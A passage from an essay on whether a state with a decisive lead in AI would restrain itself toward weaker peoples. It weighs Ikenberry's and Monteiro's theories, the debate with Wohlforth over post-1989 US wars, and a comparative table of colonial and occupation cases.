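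A decisive lead in AI would weaken both of a leading state's reasons to make Ikenberry's bargain. The state accepts restrictions partly because ruling by force is expensive, and machines could make it cheaper. It also gives up some present gains to secure its position for later, when it may be weaker. A government that expected its lead to last forever would have much less reason to make that trade. Ikenberry's theory therefore most strongly supports the hope for restraint when the leader has a large advantage but expects to lose it.

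### The United States without a rival

The Soviet Union's collapse left the United States as the world's only great power, which makes the years after 1989 the closest modern parallel to having a single leading state. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, published in the winter of 2011–12, found that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since then. He counted the wars over Kuwait and Kosovo and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. He compared this with earlier periods by working out how much of the time an average great power spent at war:

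| Period | Great powers | Share of years at war |
|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Several | 18% |
| 1946–1989 | Two | 16% |
| 1990–2011 | One | 59% |

Monteiro attributes the increase to the lack of a rival patron. During the Cold War, an American attack on a weak state might have brought in the Soviet Union, so Washington had to be careful. After 1989, a government that defied Washington had no other superpower to turn to. It might then try to build up its own weapons, as North Korea did, and the United States might attack to prevent this. Monteiro expects such wars even if the leading state only wants to preserve the existing order, because weak states can't be sure that its aims won't change.

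The American political scientist William Wohlforth had argued that a world with one great power would be peaceful. Wohlforth (2012) replied to Monteiro that his measure is "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He writes that the period after 1990 was the most peaceful on record by almost any other measure, including the one he thinks may be best, a person's chance of dying in organised violence.

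Monteiro's comparison also exaggerates the change in American behaviour. His Cold War figure averages the United States with the Soviet Union, and nearly all of its 14 war years seem to be American, from Korea and Vietnam. If 13 of them were, the United States was at war for about 30 percent of the Cold War, and that share roughly doubled after 1989 rather than nearly quadrupling.

Wohlforth and Monteiro can both be right. A single great power may prevent wars between other countries while fighting more wars of its own, making the average person safer but the people of a few defiant countries much less safe. Support from a great power's rival can also both protect and harm a weaker people. Soviet and Chinese support helped North Vietnam survive, but it also helped prolong a war that killed enormous numbers of Vietnamese.

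Monteiro acknowledges that two decades and four wars are too little evidence to settle the matter. Later events are broadly consistent with his explanation. The war in Afghanistan went on until 2021, and when American forces seized Venezuela's president in 2026, neither Russia nor China sent troops to stop them. But Monteiro says his theory would no longer apply if one state could control how every other state behaved abroad. The theory is therefore a better guide to a large lead in AI than to a decisive one.

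### What the harm depended on

| Case | Gap in power | Rival patron | What the stronger side wanted | Result for the population | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain in Mexico and Peru | Large, with local allies | None | Silver, tribute, labour, converts | Domination and mass harm | Need for live workers |
| Leopold in the Congo | Very large | None | Rubber and ivory | Domination and mass harm | Publicity in Europe |
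| Germany and the Herero | Very large | None | Land and cattle | Mass harm | Orders from Berlin, too late |
| Britain in the first Opium War | Large at sea | None | Trade and compensation | Thousands killed, forced concessions | China's size |
| Britain against the slave trade | Large at sea | France and the US at times | An end to the trade | 150,000 people freed, Lagos annexed | Other navies, expense |
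| US in Germany and Japan | Nearly total | Soviet Union | Security, later allies | Hunger, then recovery and self-rule | Need for allies |
| Soviet Union in Eastern Europe | Very large | US, which wouldn't fight | A buffer, reparations | Domination | Risk of a wider war |
| US against weak states, 1990–2011 | Very large | None | Security, new governments | Containment, regime change, mass harm in Iraq | Difficulty of occupation |

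The size of the gap in power doesn't predict how much harm the weaker people suffered. The Japanese in 1945 were as helpless as the Congolese under Leopold, but they fared far better. A smaller gap did limit what the stronger side could attempt. In China in 1842, the British could win any battle near the water but couldn't have policed the interior. AI would remove such limits, but it wouldn't give a government any new reason to do harm.

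What the stronger side wanted is a better predictor of how it treated weaker peoples. The worst cases occurred when it wanted land or labour and could take them directly. In Kenya, British settlers took some of the best farmland, and the colonial government taxed Africans partly to push them into working for wages. The United States wanted neither from occupied Japan, apart from land for military bases. By replacing workers, AI would remove Leopold's motive for terrorising the Congolese, which was to force them to work, but also Leutwein's reason for wanting to spare the Herero, which was that the colony needed their labour.

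A rival seems to help a weaker people only if the stronger state is competing with it for their support. The best evidence is that American policy towards occupied Germany became more generous in 1947, when the occupier and the occupied were the same as before but the rivalry with the Soviet Union had grown. Hungary got no such benefit in 1956, because the Soviet Union held it by force and the United States wouldn't risk a world war to free it. In Africa, European rivals mostly agreed on how to divide the continent. A state with a decisive lead in AI would have no rival to compete with, so foreigners could no longer play one power against another.

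Ideology affected what states wanted, but a country's values were a poor guide to how it would treat any particular people. Victorian Britain fought the slave trade and forced China to pay for smuggled opium, sometimes under the same ministers. Religion led some Spaniards to defend native people and others to justify conquering them. AI wouldn't directly change what people believe, but their beliefs would matter more once it had made both cruelty and kindness easy.

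Cheap rule could also keep an empire going after it stopped being worthwhile. By the 1980s the Soviet Union was supplying Eastern Europe with subsidised oil and keeping hundreds of thousands of soldiers there to hold the region. In 1989 its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, let the region's communist governments fall, partly because propping them up had become too expensive. If machines had kept order there at almost no cost, he would have had one less reason to let those governments fall.
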